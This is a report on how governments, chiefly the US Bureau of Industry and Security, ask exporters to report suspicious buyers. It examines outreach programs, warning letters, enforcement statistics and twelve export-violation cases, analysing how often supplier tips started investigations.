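A US exporter can usually turn down a suspicious order without telling anyone, so officials who want to hear about such orders have to ask. Outreach is the visits, letters and training that governments use to ask companies to watch for suspicious buyers and report them. An agency has to pick the right companies, tell them something they don't already know, ask for something specific, and then act on the answer. BIS publishes a good deal about how it approaches companies but very little about what they tell it in response.

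### Choosing which companies to approach

An agency can choose which suppliers to contact based on the goods they sell. In BIS's Project Guardian, agents contact US companies that make or export goods illicit buyers are actively seeking. The agents describe the threat and ask for help in spotting suspicious purchase requests. This is easiest for goods with only a few makers, such as corrosion-resistant alloys, because an agency could not visit every seller of a widely sold product such as vacuum pumps.

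Governments also use trade records to choose which suppliers to contact. BIS enforcement staff made 1,813 outreach contacts in fiscal year 2023, 324 of them with parties that had previously exported to Russia, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*. Contacting those companies made sense because some of their old customers probably still wanted the goods. BIS also looked for oddities in export declarations and remotely reviewed seven exporters, covering 40 transactions. Four of the seven reviews led to referrals to enforcement agents. Most of the exporters were small or medium-sized firms with no formal training in export controls.

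Seven reviews are too few to generalise from, and they concerned the exporters' own filings, not suspicious buyers. But through them, officials reached companies that might never have signed up for a seminar. Much of BIS's other outreach depends on companies coming forward. Its 2023 annual conference drew 1,312 people, 1,045 of whom paid to attend, and its seminars drew another 1,237. Its counsellors received about 39,300 phone and email inquiries. Most of these people presumably knew that export controls applied to them. A sales manager who has never heard of a catch-all control is unlikely to buy a conference ticket, though BIS's free training videos might reach a few.

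BIS gives universities closer attention. It picks those whose research puts them at higher risk and assigns an enforcement agent to each. The program covered 29 universities in 2023 and 40 by the end of 2024. Staff at these universities who are worried about a visiting researcher or an equipment order have a named person to call, unlike most small manufacturers.

### Four ways BIS warns a supplier

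In July 2024 guidance, BIS (2024) explained the four ways it warns individual companies and universities about risky buyers, apart from its public lists.

| Instrument | What BIS tells the company | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-list letter | The names of foreign parties that have supplied destinations or end users of concern, whether or not the company has dealt with them | Check any deal with them for red flags, and resolve any it finds before going ahead |
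| Project Guardian request | A party or an item to watch for | Resolve the red flag before selling. BIS also asks the company to refuse or suspend a matching order and contact the local enforcement office |
| Red-flag letter | A customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item that the company sold it before | Resolve the red flag before filling another order |
| "Is informed" letter | Certain exports, or certain activities by Americans, now need a licence | Apply for a licence before going ahead |

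Suppose BIS finds in trade data that a group of trading companies has been sending vacuum pumps to Russia. It could name them in a supplier-list letter to the Ohio pump manufacturer, even if the manufacturer had never heard of them. BIS began sending such letters in March 2024, using commercial data on shipments of the goods Russia most wants for its weapons. If one of the traders had bought pumps from the Ohio company and seemed to have diverted them, BIS could send a red-flag letter about that customer. It could use a Guardian request to ask about anyone who wanted pumps that can handle uranium hexafluoride. If officials wanted to decide on each sale themselves, they could send an "is informed" letter, in which BIS also explains how it will review the licence applications.

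BIS asks the company to report back in only one of the four, the Guardian request. A company can comply fully with a red-flag letter by dropping the customer, and BIS may never learn that the customer tried to buy more. Even under Project Guardian, calling the enforcement office is voluntary, though if the company later faces a penalty, BIS will count the call in its favour.

A private letter also warns only the company that receives it, not its competitors. BIS partly makes up for this by recommending a public list run by the Trade Integrity Project of the UK-based Open-Source Centre. The list names companies in third countries that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Any exporter can check it, including those BIS has never contacted, but the traders it names can also see it and may respond by setting up a new company.

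### Why a letter makes a later violation easier to prove

Many export charges depend on what the exporter knew. In the Cadence case, investigators had to piece this together from years of company records. A red-flag letter provides much of this evidence in advance, because it is a dated record that the government warned the company about a particular customer and explained why.

The guidance describes both red-flag letters and Guardian requests as notice of a red flag, "i.e., knowledge of high probability that a violation may occur", which is very close to the legal definition of knowledge. A company that ships anyway can hardly claim to have overlooked the problem, so its best defence is that it resolved the flag. BIS expects the company to have found and recorded "affirmative information" that the customer has stopped diverting goods. Knowingly shipping with the flag unresolved is an aggravating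 factor when BIS sets the penalty, especially if BIS itself raised the flag.

BIS seems to claim too much for some Guardian requests. A request that names a trading company gives the supplier a reason to doubt that company, but a request to watch for inquiries about a type of pump gives no evidence about whether a particular buyer is lying. A court would still have to decide what the supplier knew about that buyer. Supplier-list letters are even weaker evidence, because BIS asks the company only to look for red flags. Still, a company that sold to a party on the list without looking for them would find the sale hard to defend.

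Outreach is less friendly than it sounds, because an agent who warns a supplier about a customer also creates evidence that could later be used against the supplier. A cautious company lawyer might prefer that the agent had not come, even if the company could get credit for cooperating.

### Customs agents and a university

A second US agency, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), visits many of the same kinds of companies through Project Shield America, which the former US Customs Service started in late 2001. HSI agents, who handle customs investigations, explain the export laws to makers and exporters of arms and sensitive dual-use goods and ask them to report suspicious inquiries.

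HSI investigates arms smuggling as well as dual-use exports, and it can work with the customs officers who inspect goods at the border. But it doesn't issue export licences, so a company that is unsure whether it needs one still has to ask BIS or the State Department. A manufacturer might hear nearly the same request from two sets of agents and have to work out which to call.

Britain tried running outreach through a university rather than through investigators. Project Alpha, based at King's College London, began in 2011 with government support. It advised companies on how to avoid supplying weapons programmes, and companies could pass suspicious inquiries to the university. In its first two years it worked with more than 300 firms and trade bodies.

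A university can't prosecute or refuse a licence, which should reassure a company worried about its past sales. University researchers can also compare inquiries from competing firms. But a university can't order anyone to stop a shipment, and it normally can't check a buyer's name against secret intelligence. It has to pass serious cases to the government, so a worried company would want to know in advance whether its own name would be included.

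The figure of 300 is hard to compare with BIS's 1,813 contacts in a single year, because a trade body can share advice with hundreds of members and working with a firm may involve much more than one visit. The figure is a count of participants, so it doesn't show how many suspicious inquiries they passed on or how many of those turned out to be real. The firms that took part were probably more careful than average to begin with.

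### Acting on the answer

When a company responds to a Guardian request, it is supposed to hold the order and wait for advice from the local enforcement office. Meanwhile, the customer may go elsewhere. In its guidance, BIS sets no deadline for answering the company and doesn't promise to tell it later whether its suspicion was right. Officials may have good reasons for keeping an investigation secret, but a company that has lost a sale and heard nothing more has little reason to call again and can't learn which of its suspicions were worth reporting.

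A tip from one company may be most useful as a warning to others. BIS reviews information from industry, news reports and government data for signs of illicit buying, and it shares what it finds with other companies when it can. If the Ohio manufacturer reports the trader who asked about uranium hexafluoride, BIS could send a Guardian request about the same trader to other American pump makers. Their answers would help show whether the trader was approaching several suppliers. This only works if BIS reaches the other pump makers before any of them agrees to sell, because the trader needs only one supplier.

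### What agencies count

The published figures are patchy, and BIS reports some by fiscal year (October to September) and others by calendar year.

| Measure | Fiscal 2023 | 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement outreach contacts | 1,813 | – | – |
| Red-flag and supplier-list letters | First red-flag letters; no total | More than 40 (calendar year) | – |
| Project Guardian leads | 37 | – | – |
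| Phone and email inquiries | About 39,300 | About 30,800 (fiscal year) | 35,516 |

A dash means BIS gave no figure in its summary for that year. The number of inquiries for fiscal 2024 is calculated from the increase reported in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. The 2023 number is the sum of two offices' totals, so it may not be exactly comparable with the later ones.

In 2023 BIS listed outreach contacts among its preventive actions, alongside warning letters, detentions and seizures. The corresponding passage for fiscal 2025 lists the other three but not outreach. BIS may have made fewer contacts that year, or it may have stopped publishing the number.

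The closest thing to a measure of results is the 37 Project Guardian leads in fiscal 2023, which BIS describes as alerts to its agents about a suspicious transaction. If every lead had come from that year's outreach, BIS would have got about one lead for every 49 contacts. But BIS doesn't report where the leads came from or how many were real diversions. Some may have started with its own data, and a company might call two years after a visit or send its tip through the online form.

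Apart from that figure, BIS has mostly counted its own activity. *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology* set a goal of reaching at least 2,500 companies, foreign governments and other parties by the end of September 2025, to increase "awareness of and thus compliance with" export controls. Here BIS assumes that awareness improves compliance, which it would need to measure. Such goals usually run for two years, so the target may have been lower than the 2023 pace. The same document set targets for enforcement outcomes and end-use checks, but none for tips. In its review of 2023, BIS said it had revised its internal measures to put more weight on serious national security threats, but it did not publish the new measures.

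Counting visits can distort which firms agents choose to visit. An agent who needs 50 contacts by September can get there faster by visiting friendly firms nearby than by spending a week persuading one reluctant manufacturer of vacuum valves. Counting tips would also cause problems, because agents could raise the count by encouraging companies to report everything. A better measure would be the share of tips that led officials to act, for example by stopping a shipment or warning another supplier.

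BIS could also test whether its visits work by randomly choosing half of a group of similar firms to visit first, then comparing how many firms in each half send useful tips. If 1 percent of unvisited firms and 2 percent of visited firms sent one, BIS would need about 2,300 firms in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Visiting that many would take more than a year at the 2023 rate. A smaller test might be enough for firms that make the most sought-after items, since they should receive more suspicious inquiries.

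### More enforcement, less contact

Since early 2025 the US government has put more effort into punishing violations and less into talking to exporters. Enforcement funding first fell in March 2025, when the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved, about 10.5 percent of BIS's budget (Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*). Miller & Chevalier report that BIS then received an extra $44 million for fiscal 2026 and began hiring agents and overseas officers. BIS has requested another $215 million for fiscal 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

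Civil and criminal penalties also rose, from $16 million in calendar 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to BIS. A single case, against Cadence, appears to account for more than half of the 2025 total.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told staff on 27 March 2025 why he was reducing contact with industry. He said that BIS was a national security agency and that its communication with outsiders "should be very cabined-in", according to a recording described in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek 'Massive' Increase in China Penalties* (2025). He thought staff could honestly discuss sensitive decisions that could move markets only if nobody passed the discussions to companies. They could still talk to exporters about pending licence applications. Kessler also wanted a "massive increase in enforcement", concentrated on large cases that would deter others.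 David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, later told Congress that the risks to American technology had "never been higher", according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

There is a reasonable case for keeping future rules secret. In June 2025 a BIS employee told a public meeting that the agency was working on a rule about subsidiaries of listed companies, which became the Affiliates Rule. A listed company that heard about it early could have started rearranging its ownership.

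After that meeting, BIS cut back the public sessions of its technical advisory committees, where exporters and other experts advise it on its rules. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) describes plans to hold most public sessions online and limit them to 15 minutes. Sessions in June had run for hours, but the five most recent had each lasted less than a minute, one of them 36 seconds, and the public could not speak.

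In April 2025, some trade lawyers said they could still easily reach BIS officials, and thought Kessler's instruction covered only future policy. Matthew Axelrod, the previous head of export enforcement, said he had heard nothing to suggest that agents would stop educating companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025). By September, other lawyers were describing "radio silence". Timura and Toussaint (2026) write in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that BIS has curtailed communication between its staff and industry, though they think its new leaders may be unusually open to proposals for simpler rules. CSIS found in September 2026 that government training and outreach had slowed.

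BIS reports that its exporter services office answered 15 percent more inquiries in fiscal 2025 than the year before, which complicates this account. But a call about a delayed licence and a long discussion of a doubtful customer each count as one inquiry in that total. New rules and a licensing backlog would also have given companies more reasons to call.

Most of the critics worry that companies will lose guidance and that BIS will write bad rules without advice from those who have to follow them. Matthew Borman, a former senior official who spent more than three decades at BIS, said companies had used the open sessions to ask the agency compliance questions. Another former official recalled useful suggestions from two freight forwarders who had dialled in. Felice Laird, a trade compliance consultant, was less impressed by the old system because senior officials rarely attended and BIS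 never responded to her comments.

The same changes could also reduce the number of tips BIS receives. Kessler's reasons for secrecy don't apply to tips, since an agent can listen to a company's suspicions without revealing anything about future rules. But a sales manager with a vague worry is more likely to call an official they have met than an anonymous hotline, and many of those officials have left. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, in Transport Topics, reports staff turnover of nearly 20 percent at BIS. Higher penalties may also lead companies to call a lawyer first, and the lawyer may tell them to refuse the order without reporting it.

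On the other hand, larger fines make BIS's credit for cooperation more valuable, which gives big exporters a stronger reason to report what they see. The new agents could also make more visits than their predecessors did, if their managers want them to. BIS also plans to hire specialised engineers for the enforcement team, mainly to support criminal cases. A manufacturer worried about a strange order for vacuum pumps, for example, would want to ask an engineer who understands them.

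## How often supplier tips started major cases

Nobody outside government can say what share of export cases started with a supplier's tip. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes enforcement totals every year, but its fiscal 2025 report sorts convictions by charge, penalty and type of goods, not by how the investigation began.

BIS issued 455 warning letters that year, detained shipments 705 times and made 232 seizures. The 65 criminal convictions from its investigations and its 53 administrative cases add up to 118. If all 37 Project Guardian leads from fiscal 2023 had become cases, they would equal about a third of that total.

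That comparison is very rough, because one scheme can produce several of the 118 convictions, and many of the schemes never involved a supplier who might have been suspicious. Of the first ten defendants on BIS's list of convictions, one laundered money for Russian businesses, one sent drones to Mexico for drug smugglers, and one filed false export papers for stolen cars. Only three of the ten cases involved goods that a manufacturer might have hesitated to sell: aircraft parts for Venezuela, a precision grinding machine for Russia, and toxins and chemicals for China.

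The Justice Department describes individual cases in more detail in *Summary of Major U.S. Export Enforcement, Economic Espionage* (2014) and *Summary of Major U.S. Export Enforcement, Economic Espionage, and Sanctions-Related Criminal Cases* (2019). Both lists include only selected cases. The 2019 list usually names the agencies that investigated but seldom explains what alerted them. For example, Tao Li used aliases to approach American companies for radiation-hardened electronics and received 40 months in prison. Any of those companies could have reported him, but the entry mentions only the two agencies that handled the case.

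European data are even more limited. *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations* (Bauer and Bromley, 2019), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, cites a European Commission count of 120 breaches of export control rules across the EU in 2017, which led to 130 administrative penalties and only two criminal ones. The count doesn't include cases that prosecutors brought under sanctions or customs law, and it doesn't show how authorities learned of the breaches.

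The closest thing to an official answer dates from 2003, when David Conboy, a senior US customs investigator, told a trade conference that Customs had launched about 80 investigations in the past year, "some" of them after legitimate businesses got in touch (Government Executive, *Customs officials intensify efforts against illicit tech exports*, 2003). "Some" is too vague to show how many of the investigations began this way.

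### The ways a case can begin

Investigators can first hear about a violation in at least eight ways:

- A supplier reports a buyer. The chip maker Cobham, for example, told US counterintelligence about a phone call from a would-be buyer named Tso, according to Quartz.
- An employee reports the company, sometimes after losing their job. The trade lawyer McVey (2021), in *How Does the Government Learn About Export Violations?*, calls this "a surprisingly common source of leads".
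- A competitor complains that a company is winning orders by shipping without licences.
- A bank reports a payment, as two banks did in the Swedish valve case.
- An intelligence service learns what a foreign weapons programme is buying and tells investigators.
- An officer stops a parcel. A BIS agent detained one that a North Carolina man had left at a FedEx store, addressed to a business in China. It held 100 accelerometers, a type of motion sensor, worth nearly $20,000. The man had declared a value of $100, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.
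- Undercover agents pose as sellers or shippers and deal with buyers who may be breaking the law.
- A company discloses its own violation, as Bosch did.

These origins can overlap, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how a case began. After Cobham turned Tso away, Tso tried a distributor and this time did not mention China. The distributor was also suspicious and referred Tso to an undercover agent from the Pentagon's criminal investigation service. Someone who read only about the undercover agent would call this a sting, but two suppliers had reported the buyer first. An officer who stops a parcel may also be acting on a tip.

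Some investigations fit none of the eight categories. Spanish authorities began investigating Fluval, which had been selling valves to Iran, when they noticed that it was applying for fewer export licences. A court later fined the company €5 million, though the case went to appeal.

McVey writes for executives worried about getting caught, and so concentrates on tips about exporters rather than tips from them. McVey does quote BIS's statement on its tip form that it "relies heavily" on its partnership with business. That may well be true, but BIS would have reason to say so either way, since the form asks businesses for help.

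### Twelve cases and their origins

Without official figures, the best alternative is to trace individual cases. The table covers five American cases and the seven European ones that Bauer and Bromley studied. A case counts as a supplier tip only if a manufacturer, distributor or service provider alerted the authorities, according to officials, court papers or people directly involved. It counts as unknown if the published accounts neither confirm nor rule out such a tip.

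| Case | Goods and destination | How the investigation began | Supplier tip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI Technologies, 1988–90 | Capacitors for Iraq | The manufacturer called US Customs and the CIA | Yes |
| Karni and Khan, 2003 | Spark gaps for Pakistan, through South Africa | An anonymous South African called a US government hotline | Unknown |
| Cheng and Jamili, 2009–11 | Pressure transducers for Iran, through China | Unknown | Unknown |
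| Ismail and Khan, 2012–13 | Laboratory, electronic and aerospace items for Pakistan | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yue, 2015–18 | Atomic clocks for Hong Kong | Unknown, though the seller had questioned the buyer | Unknown |
| Spain, 2014 | Metal-forming machines for Iran | Police noticed the machines during other export investigations, working with British agencies | No |
| Netherlands, 2008–10 | Gas turbine parts for Iran | The intelligence service told financial investigators | No |
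| Germany, 2009–11 | Pistols for Colombia, through the United States | Whistle-blowers, including an employee, told a campaign group | No |
| Belgium, 2014–16 | Chemicals for Syria | Customs opened an investigation for unknown reasons | Unknown |
| Germany, 2010–11 | Valves for Iran | Unknown | Unknown |
| United Kingdom, 2010–16 | Military aircraft parts for Iran | Unknown | Unknown |
| Italy, 2011–15 | Weapons and helicopter parts for Iran and Libya | Police were investigating the mafia | No |

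Several of these entries involved a judgement. Asher Karni, a dealer in South Africa, was trying to buy triggered spark gaps for Humayun Khan, a businessman in Pakistan. Triggered spark gaps are high-speed switches that hospitals use and that can also set off a nuclear weapon. When a French supplier asked for detailed information about the end user, Karni told Khan he wouldn't go any further. Khan persuaded him to continue, and Karni went to a firm in New Jersey, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of oscilloscopes ... and proliferation risks*.

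A Commerce Department agent told PBS that his investigation of Karni began in July 2003, after a South African informant called the department's hotline. The informant could have been one of Karni's employees, a rival, or someone at a local firm that handled goods for him. The caller probably wasn't a French or American seller, but a South African freight company would count as a supplier, so it is unknown whether a supplier's tip started the case. The American manufacturer later helped by disabling the spark gaps before they were shipped.

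Among the cases whose origin is unknown, the Yue case is the most likely to have started with a supplier tip. Alex Yue, a Californian, bought atomic clocks from an American seller in early 2016, supposedly for research on cordless phones, and sent them to Hong Kong three days after they left the factory. When he tried to buy another in December 2017, the seller asked for an end-user statement and then insisted on visiting the laboratory where he said he would use it. Yue cancelled the order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced for Illegally Exporting Cesium Atomic Clocks to Hong Kong*.

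The department doesn't say in that announcement whether the seller reported him. Visual Compliance, which sells screening software, says in a blog post that the seller did. The company also says there that both defendants were still at large in Hong Kong, although agents had arrested Yue in June 2019, so the post is weak evidence. If the seller did report him, it did so after supplying the clocks that he exported illegally.

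MKS Instruments, the American maker of the goods in the Cheng case, cooperated with investigators and was not a target. Cheng supplied Iran with 1,185 of the company's pressure transducers, sensors that can be used in centrifuge plants, and was sentenced to nine years in prison, according to ICE's *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*. *Chinese citizen's involvement in the supply of MKS pressure transducers to Iran* (Stewart, Stricker and Albright, 2014) traces the sales to an American company's Chinese subsidiary. In a related case, the U.S. Department of Justice accused a man named Hu of using fraudulently obtained export licences to get transducers to China. Evidence against Hu may have led investigators to Cheng, or MKS may have noticed something itself.

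Cooperation is weak evidence of a tip, since almost any company would cooperate once federal agents started asking about its products in Iran.

It is unclear how some of the European cases began. In Belgium, activists at Syrian Archive found the chemical shipments in UN trade data, but when they contacted customs they learned that a criminal investigation was already under way. British officials had blocked one of the aircraft-parts exports as early as 2010 and questioned the main defendant twice that year. Bauer and Bromley don't say what first drew the officials' attention.

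The German valves were part of the large order for Iran's reactor at Arak. Officials had warned the main defendant, Rudolf Mayer, by letter and phone that Iranian buyers were looking for such goods. Mayer claimed he had received no relevant inquiries, though he had already signed contracts to supply them. An honest answer would have been a supplier tip, but the investigation started some other way.

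### The capacitor order

CSI Technologies, a Californian manufacturer, had been selling capacitors to the Iraqi government for years, mainly for radar and radio transmitters. Capacitors store electrical energy and can release it very quickly. In late summer 1988, Iraq placed an order with specifications that fitted only a nuclear bomb detonator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fishy Order From Iraq Put Sting in Operation* (1990). CSI's president, Jerold Kowalsky, recognised the specifications because his company had sold detonators to the US defence industry since 1969. He called US Customs and the CIA.

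Investigators persuaded Kowalsky to pretend to cooperate with the buyers. He met them in London in February 1989 and again that September, when he brought an undercover customs agent who posed as a CSI executive and recorded the conversation. Two Iraqi officials told them the capacitors were for lasers, then said they were for aerospace. The agent warned that the US government probably wouldn't license the export. An employee of Euromac, the British company acting as middleman, suggested mislabelling the carton, and the next day she proposed the label "computer room air-conditioning units", according to the indictment.

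CSI built the capacitors, collected payment in three instalments and shipped them in March 1990. Police and customs agents seized the shipment at Heathrow Airport as it was being loaded onto a plane for Baghdad, and arrested six people. In a statement published by the IAEA, Iraq maintained that the capacitors were for a laser system and had many industrial and scientific uses.

Most of the checks companies run on new orders would have missed this one. The customer was familiar, so a name search would have turned up nothing new. The contract was for 85 capacitors costing $10,490 in total, so a company that looked closely only at its larger sales might never have examined it. The warning sign was in the technical specifications, which reached someone who had spent years selling the same device to the American military. A distributor would probably have passed them along without understanding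 them.

Kowalsky's call also achieved much more than a refusal would have. Other companies made such capacitors, even in CSI's part of California, so the Iraqis could have tried one of them. Investigators kept the Iraqis talking for 18 months and learned how they planned to evade export rules and what else they wanted. The buyers also asked about krytrons, fast switches for detonating nuclear weapons, but that order never went through.

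For this one order, Customs needed undercover agents, British intelligence officers to watch the meetings, and a company president willing to pretend to help for a year and a half. Customs could not have put that much work into every odd inquiry.

### The hybrid couplers

Muhammed Ismail and his two sons, Kamran and Imran Khan, bought American goods for Pakistani government bodies that US companies could not supply without a licence. They had several small companies in Connecticut and told sellers that the goods would stay in the United States. *Case Study* (Leahy and Stricker, 2018) uses the indictment to reconstruct four of their purchases.

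The first was a spectrometer, an instrument for identifying radioactive materials, which the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission wanted. The supplier asked for an end-user form. Imran Khan named one of the family's companies, Brush Locker Tools, as the end user, and the supplier accepted this and quoted about $26,000. It delivered the instrument to the address of a grocery store. The family then sent it to Pakistan in a package labeled as a portable vacuum, a surge protector and accessories, worth $470.

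In February 2013 Pakistan's space agency asked for twelve hybrid couplers, radio components that split a signal in two. Ismail and Imran Khan sent the request to several American suppliers. One in Wyoming refused because it couldn't export the parts. A distributor in Massachusetts offered eleven for $18,942 and copied the manufacturer on the offer.

The manufacturer told Imran Khan, "I have reason to believe that these parts might be ultimately exported", because several other people had recently asked for the same part in the same quantity. US export rules treat "reason to believe" as knowledge. The manufacturer then asked Khan to check with his customer. Five days later, he replied that the couplers would stay in the country and raised his order from ten to eleven.

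The manufacturer sent him a purchase order that made the buyer responsible for obeying export law. That autumn, it shipped the couplers to the grocery store in two packages, with warnings against exporting them without a licence. The family sent the first ten on to Pakistan, described as "a cable connector and flash light". They charged their customer about $2,400 more than they had paid for the eleven couplers.

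Leahy and Stricker harshly criticize the sellers, noting that a quick internet search would have shown the grocery store. The criticism seems fair in the manufacturer's case, because it had spotted the sort of pattern that officials ask suppliers to look for, then told the suspect about it and accepted his word. A call to BIS might have let agents compare information with the supplier in Wyoming and intercept the couplers before they left the country. The three men remained free until late 2016, more than three years after the manufacturer first wrote to Imran Khan.

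The case still counts as unknown because the manufacturer might have reported the order after letting it through, or the Wyoming company might have called the authorities after refusing. Investigators later obtained the family's emails, but Leahy and Stricker don't explain what led the investigators to look.

### A range instead of a single share

Of the twelve cases, one began with a confirmed supplier tip, four began in some other way, and seven are unknown. That gives two limits:

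lowest share = confirmed / all = 1 / 12 ≈ 8 percent

highest share = (confirmed + unknown) / all = (1 + 7) / 12 ≈ 67 percent

The range is wide because the origins of more than half the cases are unknown. The lowest share would rise to 17 percent if the blog is right about the atomic clocks, and the highest would fall to 58 percent if Karni's anonymous informant had no connection to a supplier.

Suppliers started one in five of the cases whose origin is known. There is little reason to think the unknown cases began in the same ways, because an intelligence service has more reason to hide its part in a case than a campaign group does.

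Supplier tips started at least one and possibly all five of the American cases, but at most three and possibly none of the seven European ones. This is partly because the defendants in four of the European cases (the Dutch one, the Belgian one and both German ones) included people who ran the company supplying the goods. They were unlikely to report themselves, so a supplier tip would have had to come from a company further up the chain, such as a component maker. Supplier tips started between 13 and 75 percent of the other eight American and European cases.

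Twelve cases are too few to show how often supplier tips start major cases, even if the origin of every case were known. If the twelve were a random sample and exactly one had begun with a supplier tip, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from under 1 percent to about 38 percent.

The evidence shows that suppliers started at least one very serious case among these twelve, and it rules out that they started nearly all of them. The records governments have published aren't good enough to show whether suppliers start most export cases or hardly any.

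### Why the cases may not be typical

The twelve cases aren't a random sample. Bauer and Bromley chose theirs to illustrate the difficulties of investigating and prosecuting, which probably favours long cases with foreign shell companies over simple ones where a manufacturer called the police. The American cases attracted attention from journalists, researchers or government press offices, usually because they involved nuclear goods.

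Adding just two cases changes the range to 21 to 71 percent and more than doubles the lowest share, so the choice of cases matters a lot. In one, two suppliers reported Tso's attempt to buy microchips. The other, which Conboy described in 2003, was against Fadi Boutros, an Iraqi immigrant with a front company in San Diego. It began when an American firm told Customs about a request for a boiler system, after matching the serial numbers to a plant in Iraq that was bombed in the 1991 Gulf War.

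Conboy said the firm called after a presentation about Project Shield America. The dates don't quite fit, since the same article places the undercover operation in the late 1990s and Customs didn't start the project until late 2001. The call may well have happened as he said, but he was speaking to exporters whose help he wanted. Officials have a reason to tell such stories, so supplier tips may be overrepresented among the case origins that become public.

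Secrecy can also hide supplier tips. BIS promises to keep tipsters' names from the public, and a company that has informed on a customer may not want other customers to know. Prosecutors have little need to explain how a case began. As Conboy pointed out, they have to prove that the exporter knew the law and set out to get around it, and they can do that with emails and shipping records. BIS says it was one of the two lead investigators in the Super Micro server case but doesn't say what prompted the investigation.

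Bauer and Bromley list using intelligence in court among the main difficulties of prosecuting export cases in Europe, where customs officers may receive only a redacted version. If agencies hide intelligence sources more often than suppliers, the unknown cases include fewer supplier tips than assumed in the highest share, but they include more if agencies mostly hide suppliers. The published accounts don't show which agencies hide more often, intelligence sources or suppliers.

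The most important bias is that a list of convictions can miss sales that suppliers stopped. If a supplier refuses an order and reports the buyer, and the buyer then gives up, there may be no violation to prosecute. The case involving the couplers appears in such a list because the manufacturer sold them. The carbon fibre company's reports of several suspicious inquiries in 2012 wouldn't appear, though they may have done more good than a tip that led to a trial.

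An invented example illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose suppliers report 100 buyers in a year, and banks, employees and intelligence services together report another 100. Most of the buyers that suppliers report have bought nothing, so only 5 of those reports lead to prosecutions. The other sources mostly report exports that have already happened, and 25 of their reports lead to prosecutions. Suppliers would then have made half of the reports but started only 5 of the 30 cases, or 17 percent.

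The share of cases that started with a supplier's tip is therefore a poor measure of how useful suppliers' reports are. It also leaves out what suppliers do once an investigation is under way, such as disabling Karni's spark gaps.

Governments could safely publish figures on how cases begin. Bauer and Bromley suggest a central EU database of export violations, which would at least let officials in different countries share court rulings. It could also record how each case began. Publishing the origin of a named case might expose the tipster, since only one or two companies may make the part in question. But BIS, which already counts its warning letters, could safely publish yearly totals for all its closed cases, with separate counts for those that began with suppliers, banks and employees.

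## Why suppliers miss diverted orders

A supplier can report a buyer only if something about the order looks wrong. In many diversions, the manufacturer sees nothing wrong because the suspicious part happens at another company or after the goods arrive. Its products can end up in a foreign missile even if it checks names, asks sensible questions and keeps good records.

### Where the manufacturer loses sight of the goods

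Many manufacturers sell through distributors, so they may never deal directly with a buyer they would have found suspicious. Rittener (2024) told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Jeff Rittener* that Intel sells most of its chips to large manufacturers, but that distributors let smaller customers buy many companies' products in one place and offer them credit, delivery and technical support. Intel gets sales reports from its distributors and screens their customers' names, but it often cannot see where the chips go after that.

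Orders for cheap goods are hard to check carefully because a check takes about as long for a $50 order as for a $500,000 one. Texas Instruments, which makes basic chips for everything from toothbrushes to air conditioners, has more than 100,000 customers and screens over 4 million orders a year (Thompson, 2024, *Statement of Shannon Thompson*). Spending half an hour on each order would take about 1,000 full-time staff. The company uses software instead, and staff review tens of thousands of possible matches by hand every quarter. Even at 20,000 a quarter, that is roughly one review for every 50 orders. The company cancels thousands of orders a year.

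Some buyers also have a convincing civilian use for the goods. Most of BIS's red flags describe a mismatch, such as a bakery ordering lasers, and a real electronics factory ordering ordinary components doesn't raise any of them. The factory may answer every question truthfully at the time of the sale, then sell its surplus years later to a trader the manufacturer has never heard of.

This limits what better screening can achieve. Suppose a manufacturer flags 70 percent of the diverters it deals with, as in the earlier invented example, but deals directly with the diverter in only 30 percent of diversions. It will then flag 21 percent of all diversions (0.7 × 0.3). Perfect screening would raise that only to 30 percent, and catching the rest would depend on distributors and later sellers.

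### Company C and its stockist

A British manufacturer of fluid control products discovered this problem partly by luck. *UK civil nuclear company*, a 2014 case study by researchers at King's College London, calls it Company C. Some of its products need an export licence because they have nuclear uses. The company found suspicious inquiries fairly easy to spot. When a middleman asked for a product for a civil nuclear plant in China, the company was wary because such plants usually buy directly or through a state purchasing body. It made some checks, was still dissatisfied and refused.

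A few months later, a Company C representative was on a sales trip in China when the company's local agent happened to arrange a visit to the same plant. There he met the middleman, who introduced himself as "Tiger", and saw paperwork indicating that the plant had installed a Company C product in the place the original request had described. He noted the product number, and records in Britain pointed to a UK stockist, a distributor that holds goods ready for sale. The plant had bought the product through an agent based in Britain.

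The stockist said he hadn't realised that such an export needed a licence, because a product of that specification wasn't on the control list. The researchers say only that he may have broken the law, since the plant was civilian and the catch-all rule they cite concerns weapons of mass destruction. The more immediate worry was safety, as the product was designed for the oil and gas industry and wasn't certified for a safety-critical role in a nuclear plant. However, the plant turned out to be using it where it posed little risk.

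Company C's own screening worked, since it turned the middleman away. It might have prevented the sale by also warning its stockists about him and checking that they understood export law. The account comes from an interview with one former managing director, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. But the company learned of the sale only because its representative visited the plant, and most manufacturers never see where their products end up.

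### Western electronics in Russian weapons

The flow of Western electronics to Russia is a much larger test. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of chips and other components that Russia needed for weapons. Many of these parts had not needed a licence before.

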